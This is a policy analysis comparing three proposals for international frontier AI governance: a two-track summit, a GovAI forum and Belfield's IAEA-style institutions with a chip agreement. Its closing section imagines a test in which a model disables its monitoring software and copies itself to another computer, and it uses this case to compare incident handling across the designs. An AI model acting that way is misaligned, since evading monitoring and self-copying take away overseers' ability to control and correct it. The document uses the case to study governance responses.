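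Track 1 would cover the governance of advanced AI, including cross-border risks and ways to make national regulations compatible. Track 2 would involve a wider group of countries and explore how AI can serve the public interest. Questions of safety could arise in either track.

The memo suggests criteria for joining Track 1, such as a country's AI capabilities, experts and regulations, and whether it has jurisdiction over leading developers. The likely members are Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the UAE, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. This list adds China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the UAE to Rishi Sunak's small group at Bletchley. Leading AI companies would join as members or observers.

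Track 1 is not a like-minded security group, because it includes China and its membership criteria measure capability more than trust. The United States would have no more reason to reveal its test prompts there than it had on the first day of the Bletchley summit, when attendance was broad. The members could still agree on which warning signs should make a developer stop, or on how to report an accident.

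Track 1 members would choose each host two years in advance from the countries that bid, and hosting would rotate between regions. A committee of Track 1 members would set the Track 1 agenda, and the host would set the agenda for Track 2. A small permanent staff would provide continuity. Officials and experts would hold technical meetings between the annual summits.

The memo contains no rules on secrecy and no detailed procedure for passing information between the tracks. Track 2 countries would probably depend on public declarations, scientific reports and whatever Track 1 members chose to tell them. The memo recommends regular contact with the UN and with the International Network of testing institutes, but warns that relying heavily on the Network could make China feel excluded.

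The co-authors recognise that a focus on advanced AI may create artificial divisions and that a fixed inner group could look elitist. They see keeping governments committed as a bigger problem than choosing the right structure. The Oxford Martin School renewed the proposal in its July 2026 update and warned that wider public engagement should not displace sustained work on frontier AI. The summits still had no such structure, and American opposition to anything resembling global governance makes one harder to agree on, even though the United States would be part of the inner track.

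### GovAI's case for a narrower purpose

Before the Paris summit, Velasco had also written an analysis, *The AI Summit Series*, for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation. Velasco asked what the summits could offer that the G7, the G20, the UN and other forums could not. Heads of government and chief executives cannot attend every meeting on AI, and Velasco expected them to stop coming if the summits covered the same subjects as other forums.

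She proposes a forum that focuses on advanced AI, gives companies and civil society a substantial role, and works closely with the testing institutes. She credits the summits' openness to companies for the safety commitments at Seoul, and thinks a meeting of states alone could not have produced them. Governments, companies and other participants might have equal representation on planning committees, but governments would make the final decisions.

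Velasco wants the summits to help the institutes agree on a research agenda, arrange to share data, and develop common tests. The summits might later support a framework for responding quickly to new AI risks. Velasco doesn't say what would stay confidential, but the data-sharing agreements would presumably settle that. Civil society groups could then help plan the institutes' work without seeing the most sensitive results.

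The analysis also does not list which countries should take part. Working closely with the institutes has become more awkward since Velasco wrote it, because the British and American institutes both began focusing more on security in 2025 and the Network still excludes China. A summit built around the institutes' work could gradually become a group of like-minded countries without any government openly deciding that it should.

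### Four linked institutions

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher and one of Velasco's co-authors on the two-track memo, proposes a much more ambitious plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Governments would build its four parts over years or decades.

Countries would first regulate frontier AI at home. Companies would have to notify their government before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, initially 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Over time, regulators could require a risk assessment before training and block the release of any model that failed its tests.

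An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would then develop common standards, check that companies and states followed them, and help countries share the benefits of AI. It would start by comparing companies' published promises with what they did, and might eventually inspect data centres. Belfield thinks it would probably consist of US allies and exclude China, because of general rivalry, Chinese objections to chip controls, and Western fears of espionage.

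The third part, a Secure Chips Agreement, borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. This might work because very few companies can make these chips, which account for fewer than one in 400,000 chips. They also become outdated quickly, so a country needs continuing access to new ones.

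Finally, the United States, its allies and leading companies would pool their money, chips and expertise to train frontier models together. The computers would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them. The United States would consult its allies but would probably make the decisions itself. Belfield compares this project with private and purely national ones and judges it the best of the three for legitimacy and safety but the least feasible.

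Allies would receive test results confidentially. The public would probably see versions with sensitive details removed, and the partnership could share redacted results with rivals to reassure them. Belfield also warns that secrecy can prevent officials from checking their assumptions. During the Cold War, secrecy contributed to exaggerated American fears of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. He suggests protecting whistleblowers and having strong oversight by Congress and the courts.

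#### Would other countries accept it?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. According to one of them, the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed because the Soviets suspected that the United States wanted to make its lead permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only later, when both superpowers were vulnerable and each saw an advantage in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

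China could make a similar objection to Belfield's plan. He replies that his chip agreement at least gives excluded countries a way to regain access, which current export controls do not. His reply would be more persuasive if China had a say in the standards it had to meet. Hatz also notes that groups of technologically advanced states risk worsening global inequality.

The allies might also hesitate, because they would be helping to pay for models that the United States controlled. After the American restrictions of 2026, they would probably want a binding guarantee of access before committing large sums, but the United States might refuse to bind itself.

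The plan also assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or training spread across many locations, would weaken the case for the plan. A developer might then build a dangerous model without reaching the threshold or buying enough advanced chips to attract attention.

### The designs compared

| Design | Who is inside | What is secret | How information passes | What could make it fail |
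|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School's two-track summit | Track 1: about 15 countries, including China, and the EU, with leading companies. Track 2: a wider group | No rules proposed | Probably through declarations, scientific reports and informal contacts | Governments lose interest or cannot agree who belongs in Track 1 |
| Velasco's forum for GovAI | Governments, companies and civil society; no list of countries | Left to the institutes' data-sharing agreements | Joint working groups and the testing institutes | Too many subjects; leaders stay away; the institutes' membership shuts out China |
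| Belfield's four institutions | Mainly the United States, its allies and major companies | Model weights and sensitive test details | Confidential results for partners; redacted ones for the public and rivals | Allies distrust Washington; rivals reject the rules; frontier AI needs less computing power |

### One event in all three designs

Suppose an American company is preparing to release a new model. In a final test, the model switches off the software that monitors it and starts copying itself to another computer. The testers stop it before it causes any harm, but they are not sure they could do so again.

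An international forum can't help with an AI incident until someone outside the developer knows about it. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require developers to write a "national security case" before they release a frontier model to the public, explaining why the model is acceptably safe. Anything that weakened a claim in this document would count as an incident, even if no one was hurt. The developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency could then coordinate containment and investigate the cause. However, a developer that had not yet finished the document might argue that the duty to report did not apply.

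In the two-track summit, American officials could tell the Track 1 members that the model had evaded its monitoring and describe the warning signs. They would have good reason to include China, since a Chinese company might soon train a similar model. They would probably withhold the method, which could reveal how the developer protects its systems. But the next meeting might be months away, and the memo gives the summit's staff no role in emergencies. The officials would have to send the warning another way, such as through the US-China incident channel agreed in September 2026, and the other Track 1 members might not hear until much later.

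Velasco's forum could be more useful for finding out whether other models behave the same way. The testing institutes might already have a data-sharing agreement, so testers in Britain, Japan and Kenya could start checking models before the next summit. Companies in the working groups could check their own models too, though the American company might not want to tell its competitors about the failure. The forum would still need the rapid-response framework that Velasco mentions only as a later ambition. Without it, the institutes could show that a danger was widespread but have no agreed way to get companies to act.

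The four institutions would have the most power to act. The American regulator could block the release, and the International AI Agency could share the results with its members in confidence, tighten its standards and check whether other companies followed them. The chip agreement would have little effect in the first few days. If the allied partnership had trained the model itself, its members would already know about the project and could object to continuing, but the US government would probably make the final decision.

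China would be the main difficulty. The redacted test results that Belfield expects to reassure rivals could instead alarm China's leaders. They would learn that an American-led project had built a model it could not reliably control, but they would not get the details they needed to defend their own networks. Proof that training had stopped might reassure them more. The partnership could eventually provide that proof through monitoring like that used in arms control, but Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase of his plan.

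If the monitoring software was a widely sold product, companies in countries outside all three designs would also need a repair. Brazil, for example, is not on the suggested list for Track 1, has no institute in the Network, and is not among the allies Belfield names for the partnership. Its government would have to wait for a public announcement, and none of the three proposals specifies who must make one.
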